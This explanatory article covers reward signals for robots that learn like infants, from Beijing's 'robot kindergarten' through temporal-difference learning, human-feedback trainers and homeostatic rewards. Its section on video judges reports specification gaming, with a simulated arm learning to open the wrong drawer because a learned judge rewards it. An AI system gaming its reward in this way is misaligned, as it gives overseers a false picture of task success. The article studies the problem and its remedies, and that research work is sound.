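# Reward signals for robots that learn like children

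## What a reward signal is and why a robot infant needs one

A reward signal is a number that a learning machine receives after each action, positive when the outcome counts as good and negative when it counts as bad. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, machines use these numbers to improve their behaviour by trial and error. The number is easy to supply for a chess program, because the rules of chess determine who has won. A robot that has to learn as an infant does, by grabbing things, dropping them and falling over, has no comparable rules, so a person or some process has to determine which outcomes are good.

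On 1 September 2026, the Beijing touch-sensor maker Tashan Technology and a team led by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, opened a "robot kindergarten" in a former steelworks in the city. Hou Guangdong, Tashan's vice president of research and development, wants the robots to learn as children do, from what happens when they act, according to People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026). At an unveiling in June, Sutton cited Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one should simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, according to Leiphone's *他山科技联合图灵奖得主萨顿共建“机器人幼儿园”* (2026). China had more than 70 robot training grounds in operation by the end of June, according to Chen's *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”* (2026), but Hou says they mainly have robots copy movements that people demonstrate.

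Each robot at the kindergarten is to wear an electronic skin. The skin on the fingertips senses temperature and the strength and direction of a force, while the skin on the limbs and trunk senses collisions and how hard they were. Robots with this skin can pick up tofu and crisps without breaking them, and when someone gripped one robot's arm firmly, it said "ouch". Hou calls a fall a kind of feedback too, since the robot can learn from it what to avoid. Zhang (2026), in *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, describes the same approach to collisions, in which a robot that walks into a wall records the event, tries again and adjusts its movement.

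Hou also told Chen that when the surroundings give no immediate feedback, a robot can give itself "rewards" and explore out of curiosity. Understanding how a learner can reward itself requires some of the theory below.

Very little is public about how well any of this works. The one concrete result is that a small spider-like robot, with no prior training and a reward only for moving ahead, learned to walk forward in "maybe 40 minutes". *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (China Economic Net, 2026) quotes this figure from Kris De Asis, a senior researcher in Sutton's group, who called it a very specific case. A humanoid has to cope with far more, including balance, energy use and temperature. About ten robots ran, walked and waved during the media tour, but human operators were steering them by remote control, so the display is not evidence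 of learning. Zhang saw robots repeat and adjust movements, though without any measurement of how much they improved. None of the press reports cites a results paper or gives the formula for turning a fall, a grip or a discovery into a number.

There may be no settled reward formula yet. At the opening, the partners announced seven joint research topics, including the mechanisms of touch and pain sensing, and Hou describes the project as still exploratory. But the formula matters at least as much as the skin does. A pressure reading is neither good nor bad, and a fall is only a burst of sensor readings until some rule assigns it a negative reward. De Asis said that some early milestones involved hard-coded protective reflexes, which touch and temperature sensors trigger. A reflex needs no reward, but it teaches the robot nothing by itself, so the arm pulls back the hundredth time just as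 it did the first. The robot needs the negative reward to learn to keep its arm out of the way.

### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto (2018) begin the *Introduction* to their textbook with an infant that waves its arms and looks about with no explicit teacher. Their theory divides such a scene into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything those choices act on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. For the spider-like robot, the observation might be its joint angles, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward the distance its body has moved forward since the last step.

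The reward function is the rule that computes the reward, and in most applications an engineer writes it by hand. Learning changes the policy, which is the rule that picks the action. If an action leads to low reward, the policy may shift towards another action the next time the situation comes up.

A reward is much less informative than an instruction. A teacher, in the machine-learning sense, supplies the correct action. A reward, as Barto points out in his survey article *Reinforcement Learning*, only scores the action the robot took, so the robot has to try alternatives to find out whether they would have scored better. The field has never fully resolved how much a robot should experiment, since it will miss anything better if it always repeats what has worked so far, and it gets no benefit from what it has found if it always experiments.

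Rewards also tend to arrive late. A robot may need many movements to reach an object and get paid only for the last of them. So the learner's objective is a sum of future rewards, which the theory calls the return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81. The value function is the learner's estimate of the return from a given situation.

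How does a robot come by such estimates? The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* singles out as the most central and novel idea in the field. Its simplest form is a single line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The robot was in situation s, received reward r and ended up in situation s′. V(s) is its estimate of the value of s. The bracket is the gap between that estimate and a new one based on one further step of experience, and the learning rate, α, sets how much of the gap to close.

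Take a robot that gets a reward of 1 for plugging itself into its charger and 0 for everything else. On the way it passes through two situations: it sees the charger from across the room, and then it stands beside it. The trip ends when it plugs in. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and the discount 0.9, with all values at 0 to begin with. On the first trip, crossing the room earns nothing and leads to a situation whose value is still 0, so the estimate for "across the room" stays where it was. Then the robot plugs in, and the value of standing beside the charger becomes

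0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.

On the second trip, crossing the room again earns nothing, but this time it leads somewhere with a value. The estimate for "across the room" becomes

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

If the robot keeps making the same trip, the two values climb towards 1 and 0.9.

The sight of the charger now has a value that no engineer gave it. Psychologists make a similar distinction in animals. A primary reward is built in, like food for a hungry infant, while a secondary reinforcer becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a primary reward. In many learning systems, a rise in predicted return also works as a reward, so the robot can learn to cross the room without waiting for the plug to go in. All of these learned values depend on the built-in reward, so if an engineer changes what the robot gets the 1 for, every estimate will change after enough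 further experience.

The mathematics does not specify what that built-in reward should be. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the theory takes a reward signal as given and does not cover the processes that generate it. He counts this as an advantage, because the same algorithms then work with any source of reward. Someone building a robot infant must therefore make the hardest decision, what to reward, before the algorithm starts.

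### The critic inside the robot

An animal's reward signal is computed by a part of its nervous system that Barto calls the critic. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2005) also place the critic in the animal's head in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A pat on the head or a word of praise is a stimulus like any other until the critic converts it into a reward signal. Diagrams of the learning loop usually show reward arriving from the environment, which Barto thinks misleads people about animals and robots.

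They therefore split the environment in two. The external environment is the room, the toys and the people. The internal environment is everything in the body except the learning component, which for a robot would include the battery, the temperature sensors and the critic. The theory's "agent" is then only the part of the robot that learns from reward, and much of the robot's own body counts as environment.

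Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. By this test, motors and sensors are usually outside. The computation of reward is outside too, wherever it physically happens, because it defines the task. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to change it.

This helps explain Hou's remark about robots that reward themselves. In Barto's account, one part of the robot scores what another part does, using a rule that the learning part does not control and that somebody still has to supply. If the learning part could set its own reward, it could give itself the maximum for lying still and would have nothing left to learn.

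Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reward. Extrinsic reward is for an outcome outside the learning process, such as food or praise. Intrinsic reward depends on the learner's own knowledge or skill; a robot might get it for an event it failed to predict. Barto argues that this distinction doesn't match the split between internal and external environments. How rewarding water is depends on thirst, which is internal, and curiosity usually needs an external object. He places extrinsic and intrinsic rewards on a continuum. At the extrinsic end are activities like eating, which bear directly on survival and reproduction. Play is near the intrinsic end because it contributes to them less directly and less certainly. Robot designs can usually be sorted more roughly, by whether the reward formula uses something like a battery level (extrinsic) or a prediction error (intrinsic).

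Singh and colleagues built a simulated playroom that has both kinds of reward. The agent has an eye and a hand, and the room holds a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. Whenever the light or sound changed, the agent received an intrinsic reward of τ(1 − P), where P is the probability its learned model had given to that change and τ is a constant. The reward was therefore large for a surprising change and close to zero for a familiar one. The agent mastered the light first. As its predictions improved, the reward for the light shrank and the agent moved on to harder things. Making the monkey cry out takes a sequence of 14 actions, which the agent learned fairly quickly by building on the simpler skills it already had.

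Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. First, the plots of skill learning cover 25 million actions, which would take a physical robot more than nine months at one action per second. Second, although the reward was intrinsic by almost any standard, the designers had decided in advance that changes in light and sound were the events worth noticing.

### Four things "goal" can mean

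Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement-learning problem. But "goal" also has other meanings in discussions of robots, and it is easy to confuse them. The spider-like robot is a useful example.

The robot's designers presumably intend it to walk. The reward function instead scores forward movement, so a robot that slid on its belly could score just as well as one that walked. The value function uses the robot's experience so far to predict how much forward movement will follow from each posture. Such predictions can be badly off. After two trips to the charger, for example, the estimate for "across the room" was 0.225, when the correct figure was 0.9. Finally, the robot acts to bring about some outcome, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour, including in places where it has never trained.

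Any of these can differ from the others. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game, because the reward function failed to capture what the designer intended. Value and immediate reward differ even when nothing has gone wrong. Learners of this kind choose by value, so a robot will cross a stretch of floor that gives no reward if it predicts a charger at the far end. Behaviour can differ from all the rest. If the charger has always stood by the window and someone moves it, the robot may still head for the window, though no one intended that and the reward function gives no reward for going there.

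We need these distinctions for a robot that is still learning, even if we accept what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. When a company announces that its robot "wants" to explore, it usually has evidence for only one of the four, the reward function, because engineers write that part.

### A robot on a play mat

In this example, a robot infant on a play mat leaves its charger, reaches a rattle and shakes it, all in one time step. Its designers have set target levels for its energy and warmth, and a shortfall is how far a level is below its target. The robot also predicts what the rattle will sound like, and its error is the difference between the predicted and actual sounds. If a caregiver (a person or machine that tends, teaches or responds to the robot) is present, the robot also has a shortfall of attention.

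| Quantity | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shortfall | 4 | 5 |
| Warmth shortfall | 3 | 3 |
| Error in predicting the rattle's sound | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attention shortfall, if a caregiver is present | 2 | 1 |

The table doesn't show whether shaking the rattle was a good thing to do, because it contains no reward. There are five main proposals for where the reward should come from, and the reward for this step depends on which one is used.

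A teacher could watch the robot and score the step, and that score would be the reward. A reward based on bodily needs would be negative, because the robot ended up with less energy and no warmer. A curiosity reward would be positive, because the robot now predicts the rattle better. A reward from a built-in social drive would also be positive, but only if a caregiver was there to pay attention. The remaining proposal is to let evolution or an automated search produce the reward function by trying many candidates and keeping those whose learners do best on some separate measure of success. The score for the rattle would then depend on which candidate survives.

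Barto's survey mentions that a designer can also combine several of these in a weighted sum. On the play mat, the weights would determine whether the robot learns to return to the rattle or stay by its charger.

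## Reward from a teacher's judgement

If a teacher rewards the robot by pressing a button when it does well, nobody has to write a reward formula. In the extreme version of this idea, a robot infant's goal is whatever its teacher approves of.

A teacher's judgement is a plausible source of reward because many things people want from a robot, such as a tidy room or a gentle handshake, are defined only by somebody's judgement. A formula for them would only be a guess at that judgement. Judging is also easier than demonstrating. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that only an expert can demonstrate helicopter flying, while anyone who can tell good flying from bad can give feedback on it. A teacher can also look ahead and reward the robot for setting off for its charger, long before it plugs in. If the teacher later wants different behaviour,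 they can start rewarding that instead.

### Turing's child machine

Sutton's remark about simulating a child's mind draws on Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which compares that mind to a notebook with little written in it, for education to fill. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". A reward signal would make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine feels anything.

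Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes Turing's "P-type" machine of 1948, a computer whose program started out with gaps. The machine filled the gaps with tentative instructions, which a teacher could cancel with a "pain" signal or make permanent with a "pleasure" signal until the program was complete. Turing had no suitable computer, so a person had to carry out the machine's rules by hand with pencil and paper. He found the results disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he thought the procedure, which included leaving the pain signal on while the machine ran, was too unlike the way people teach children.

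One problem is that rewards and punishments carry little information. Turing reasoned that if a teacher can send no other messages, the pupil learns at most as much from each one as from the answer to a yes-or-no question. He imagined a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. A pupil who knew no English would need nearly five yes-or-no answers per letter, or about 127 for the whole line, which the teacher could say aloud in a few seconds.

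Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, chiefly some form of language. In his sketch, the teacher says "Do your homework now" and the machine records that the teacher said so. It already treats everything the teacher says as true, so it derives the order, and it is built to act on any order it derives. The teacher still needs rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey language, but far fewer of them. Turing also expected an educated machine to learn what its teacher's moods meant. A schoolmaster's angry expression would come to predict punishment, much as the sight of the charger came to predict reward, so the schoolmaster would no longer need to use the cane.

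### What people mean by a reward

Turing taught his machine himself. Later researchers let people who knew less about the algorithm give the reward signals, and those people used them in ways that reinforcement learning theory does not account for.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick things up, put them down and use them on each other, giving roughly 10,000 possible situations. Participants could only use the mouse to send Sophie a number between −1 and +1, at any moment, and click on an object to show what the number referred to. A standard learning algorithm treated every number as a reward for what had just happened and ignored the choice of object. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

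Many of them were trying to communicate something the algorithm could not interpret. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was no achievement to reward at that point, so they must have meant "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had used last. The algorithm still credited the rewards to her previous action.

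The rewards were also mostly positive, at 69.8% on average. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. In interviews, several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have given up on scolding Sophie because it showed no immediate reaction. Participants gave rewards more often as training went on, and some explained that they had seen their feedback was helping.

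The group was small and had more experience of machine learning than most people, and a software fault interrupted four of the sessions. Still, these results make it hard to treat a button press as a measurement of how good the last action was. It might be praise for that action, a hint about the next one or general encouragement. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, agents that take these habits into account learn faster.

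### Two ways to read the button

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, which can go wrong when a human trainer gives them. A robot that earns praise each time it approaches a ball, and nothing for backing away, can collect praise forever by rolling back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier research in which such "positive reward cycles" led to behaviour the trainer did not want.

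Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, avoids the cycles by not adding up predicted feedback over future steps. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action. At each step, if the trainer has pressed a key, TAMER moves its prediction for what it just did part of the way toward the feedback it received. It then takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback. On this view, TAMER doesn't need to plan ahead because the trainer has already considered where the action leads. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, TAMER spreads the credit for a press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second, leaving out the last 0.2 seconds because nobody reacts that quickly.

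Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by its third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tried cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. But most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make TAMER play any better. Other programs that practised alone for thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. A teacher helps the learner improve quickly at first, but the learner then stays at about the level the teacher can get it to.

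TAMER assumes that the trainer has a fairly stable opinion of each action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told online participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50. They judged the first step of that route against what they had come to expect of the dog, giving it an average of 9.8 if they had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 if an alright one and −10.8 if a good one.

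The system that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, COACH, reads a press as a comment on the learner's current policy. The quantity they have in mind is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected return from the robot's usual behaviour there. Suppose that dropping the rattle leads to a return of 0, holding it to 0.5 and shaking it to 1. While the robot nearly always drops the rattle, holding it has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of about +0.5 and earns praise. Once the robot nearly always shakes it, holding it has an advantage of about −0.5 and earns a scolding, even though holding still leads to a return of 0.5. Shaking then has an advantage close to 0, so the trainer can stop praising it. COACH applies the feedback directly to the policy. Praise makes recent actions more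 likely, a scolding makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing.

A small wheeled robot with a camera learned five behaviours using COACH, such as following a ball or hiding from it, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers, which must have helped. With TAMER, the same robot learned only the three simplest behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay still near a ball by praising it with a burst of rapid presses, which added up to a large number. Later the robot stayed still correctly and got a single press. TAMER treated the smaller number as a correction and lowered its estimate for staying still, so the praise caused the robot to unlearn the behaviour and drive off.

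A trainer may not give the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and found that it can end up with poor behaviour under all of them. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

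### Judges that watch video

All of these systems need a person at the button, which takes a lot of someone's time when a robot needs thousands of attempts. With physical robots, someone usually labels each attempt by hand, or an engineer tunes a formula by trial and error. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives. A system can work out a reward function from people's demonstrations, goals or preferences. A large pretrained model can also provide the reward. A language model can write the reward function as code, or a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can judge the robot's attempts. Vision-language models learned from pictures and sentences that people produced, so human judgement still influences the robot's reward indirectly.

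*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5, given the task instruction and a video of the whole attempt. The score reflects how far the robot got, and a learning algorithm uses it as the reward for that attempt.

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, but a judge also has to recognise failure. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure from successful videos. They changed the instructions, so a video of a robot putting a cup on a plate might be paired with an instruction to put it in a bowl. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. This gave them about 45,000 scored episodes for training. People checked the scores in a separate test set.

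The choice of a five-point score came from experiments in simulation, where robots learned noticeably faster from a judge that scored progress than from one that only reported success or failure. This seems to be because success is harder for a model to judge correctly than progress. The smaller amount of information in a yes or no (Turing's limit) doesn't seem to be the cause, since robots that got the simulator's own yes-or-no signal, which is never wrong, did slightly better than those that got progress scores.

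Lee and colleagues then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. No model did well across all the tasks, but the two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger models. A physical robot trained with rewards from the larger RoboReward model did better than when trained with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from a person.

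In the simulated tasks, more accurate judges also produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. But high average accuracy can hide an important error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a learned judge. Each training run took 5,040 attempts, more than most people would want to score. With RoboReward as judge, the success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 11.6 points. RoboReward's training had included near-miss instructions, which might have been expected to prevent this error.

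Robometer, a rival model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt, had the same weakness. Luo and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Reward during training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
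| Simulator's own record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with altered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the judge could barely tell a success from a failure in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, although the success rate and the judge's overall accuracy both looked good. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, the judge scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that made almost no progress. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

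Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with the rule that training makes a result more common if it scores higher than the results it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scores much higher than fumbling, so the robot fumbles less and opens both the right and wrong drawers more often. They used the rule to predict which of three layouts would cause trouble in a cube-stacking task. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two. This is a form of specification gaming (earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend), and it is hard to spot because the robot is also getting better at its job.

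The altered images in the last row keep the robot from getting credit for moving the wrong drawer. Before the judge scores an attempt, software redraws the scene with every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original place. This works well, but all of the training took place in a simulator, where redrawing the scene is much easier than in a real room full of toys.

Other judges have failed more plainly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a nut-assembly task using rewards from a vision-language model given no examples. The predicted reward kept rising, but the agent never completed the task. One simple precaution is to require more confidence from the judge. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false successes. Some judges have not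 yet had the most important test, which is to train a robot with them. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an openly available success detector but does not try this, and the drawer experiment shows how much a test of detection alone can miss.

### When the teacher leaves the play mat

On the play mat, the reward for the step is +1 if a teacher presses the button and 0 if nobody is there. The robot's energy and warmth affect the reward only if the teacher can see the readings and cares about them.

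Suppose the teacher has rewarded the rattle often enough for the value of shaking it to reach 1, and then goes home. To keep the arithmetic short, let each shake end the trial, so that no later value counts. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first unattended shake changes the value to

1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5

and the second changes it to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25.

After ten shakes it is about 0.001, and the robot will prefer almost anything else that gives a reward. Turing's schoolmaster would eventually have the same problem, since angry looks should lose their effect if punishment never follows.

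The algorithm is working correctly, but it cannot tell an absent teacher from an unimpressed one. A sensor that detects whether anyone is in the room would only partly help, because the robot could then learn separate values for shaking the rattle in company and alone, and would shake it only when someone was there. Children often keep doing what a parent has praised even after the parent leaves. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that praise from someone a child is attached to teaches the child which goals to have, but a plain button press does not.

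TAMER prevents the loss by skipping the update whenever the feedback is 0. Knox and Stone chose this because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the robot was already good enough. The stored prediction for the rattle stays at 1, so the robot keeps shaking it. An ordinary learner could also keep its prediction at 1 by using that prediction as the reward when no press arrives, since 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1) is still 1. COACH also keeps what it has learned, because its policy doesn't change without feedback, but it has no stored prediction it could use to score anything new.

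If the robot skips the zeros and the button can only send +1, every press moves a prediction towards 1 and nothing lowers it. The teacher therefore needs a second button for disapproval, and Knox and Stone gave their trainers two keys.

Mistakes also persist in a stored model. Suppose the robot once banged the rattle against its charger, and the teacher, who was only listening to the rattle, pressed the button until the prediction for banging reached 1. A teacher who stays can bring the prediction back to 0 with a single −1. If the teacher has gone, the robot keeps banging, whereas the ordinary learner would at least have forgotten. The video judges have the same problem on a larger scale. Luo and colleagues kept them fixed throughout training, so the judges could not learn from their mistakes, however often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

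The model also can't detect when the teacher has changed their mind, and it can only extrapolate to situations the teacher never saw. If the teacher always went home before the battery ran low, every example of approval shows a well-charged robot with a rattle. The model may then predict the same approval at an energy shortfall of 50 as at 5.

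## Reward from bodily needs such as energy, warmth and freedom from damage

A robot infant could get its goals from having a body that can fail. It would receive a reward for whatever keeps it charged, at a safe temperature and undamaged, and a punishment for whatever does the opposite. For example, if its reward depends on its battery level, a large energy shortfall counts for more than a small one. The robot can read its own battery gauge, so no teacher has to be present to score it.

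In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio argue that a machine that has to cope with an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, the same one a living organism has, which is to stay alive. They point out that engineers tend to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals they are.

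### Reward as a fall in drive

In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on bodily needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) summarises it. In his theory, the body has a need when it departs from its best state, and a drive links that need to behaviour. Food rewards a hungry animal because it reduces the drive.

A few years after Hull's book, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled machines, called tortoises, that approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. As its battery ran down, a tortoise stopped turning away from bright light, drove towards the lamp in its hutch and recharged there. Walter had built this change in behaviour into the circuit, so the tortoise could not have learned to look for the charger elsewhere if someone had moved it away from the lamp.

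Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived reward from the body's needs. Their model combines reinforcement learning with homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state. Earlier theories of regulation explained which variables an animal corrects, but not how it learns the way to water, for example. Reinforcement learning could explain that learning but took the reward as given.

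Each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has a set point. The drive, D, is the distance of all the variables together from their set points, and the reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the robot on the play mat has a drive of

D = √(energy shortfall² + warmth shortfall²).

The drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5 before the step and √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.83 afterwards, so the reward for shaking the rattle is 5 − 5.83 = −0.83. Neither the robot's better prediction of the rattle's sound nor the presence of a caregiver affects this reward. Other formulas are possible, such as a penalty for the size of the drive itself, but Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, found that the change in drive worked best of the definitions they compared.

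Under this formula, the same amount of charge earns more reward when the robot is shorter of energy. With the warmth shortfall at 3, cutting the energy shortfall from 5 to 4 earns 0.83, while cutting it from 1 to 0 earns only 0.16, because √(1² + 3²) − 3 ≈ 0.16. Charging beyond the set point would raise the drive again and earn a negative reward. A colder robot also earns less from charging. If the warmth shortfall were 10, cutting the energy shortfall from 5 to 4 would earn 0.41. Keramati and Gutkin find both effects in animals. Rats work harder for food when they have gone without it, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

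The robot should also prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. At shortfalls of 5 and 3, one certain unit of charge gives a reward of 0.83, while an even chance of two units or none gives 0.79 on average.

With Euclidean distance, though, these effects depend on the robot having a second unmet need. A perfectly warm robot would receive a reward of 1 for a unit of charge whether its energy shortfall was 5 or 1. Keramati and Gutkin therefore allow other exponents. They raise each shortfall to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the warm robot receives 25 − 16 = 9 for the charge when its shortfall is 5, and 1 when its shortfall is 1.

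Rewards of this kind cancel out over time. If the robot lets its drive rise from 5 to 5.83 and later brings it back to 5, it loses 0.83 and then earns 0.83. Without discounting, a robot that recharged at once would get the same total as one that went hungry for a week. Discounting breaks the tie, because a late recovery counts for less. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, works out the return for an episode of limited length. For a robot that runs forever it simplifies to

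D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. To get the most reward, the robot has to keep its later drives as low as it can. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence between seeking reward and keeping the body stable, and it holds only if γ is below 1. The formula also sets a limit. A robot that starts with a drive of 5 can never collect a return of more than 5.

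The robot can learn to act before a need arises because it maximises the sum of its future rewards. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents rewarded for drive reduction learned to do the same.

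Learning by trial and error is risky because some errors are fatal. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set point and moved up or down one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, none got further than 61 units away. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, which made further wrong steps less likely. This is encouraging for needs that build up slowly, like hunger, but less so for a robot infant near the edge of a table, where one more step can do all the damage.

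### Heat, touch and damage

Walking robots often have to stop because a motor has overheated, long before the battery is empty. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for it in simulation with a penalty for heat. Carrying 5 kg at one metre per second, the physical robot overheated after 19 minutes with a policy trained without the penalty, but walked for 174 minutes with the heat-aware policy, until the battery ran out. Its hottest motor was then still 14 °C below the limit, although the room was 4 °C warmer than in the other test. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, carrying nothing, the robot completed 47 laps on one battery with the heat-aware policy and overheated after 25 laps with the other.

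Ségas and colleagues used a model of how heat flows through the robot to penalise the temperatures at which the motors would eventually settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. Current temperatures would hardly have differed between a good gait and a bad one, because a training episode lasts a few seconds and an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. Over a long walk, the same 10 watts makes a difference of about 20 °C. One result of the penalty was that the robot walked on straighter legs, which takes less effort from the lower leg motors. To prevent reward hacking, the model used the commanded walking speed instead of the actual speed. Moving air cools the motors, so the robot could presumably have lowered its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded.

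This policy has no temperature input, so the robot walks the same way whether its motors are cold or close to shutdown. It behaves as if it avoided heat out of habit, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory relief becomes more valuable as the need grows. Other designs are closer to the theory. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) penalised overheating itself, but its robot became cautious even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a second policy that corrects the robot's ordinary gait according to how hot it is. Their robot carried 3 kg for over 13 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes using the ordinary gait alone. It was a different model from the Go2, so these times are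 hard to compare with the Go2's.

Combining energy and warmth in one number can also reward a robot for running out of power. Suppose the robot infant's battery dies at an energy shortfall of 10. The robot starts with shortfalls of 9 in both energy and warmth, then crawls to a radiator, which reduces its warmth shortfall to 0 but raises its energy shortfall to 10. Its drive, the combined number, falls from 12.73 to 10, so it receives a reward of 2.73 for the step that drains its battery.

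Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, object to adding needs together for this reason. An animal in a burning building could reduce its "total need" by escaping the flames and still suffocate. They accept that an agent must choose its actions by a single criterion, but they want the calculation to keep the needs separate and ensure that each is met. Changing the exponent is a simpler remedy. Ségas and colleagues faced a similar problem because one hot motor stops the robot however cool the others are. They combined the motors using an exponent of 20, which comes close to counting only the hottest. With the same exponent, the robot infant would lose about 0.7 by crawling to the radiator.

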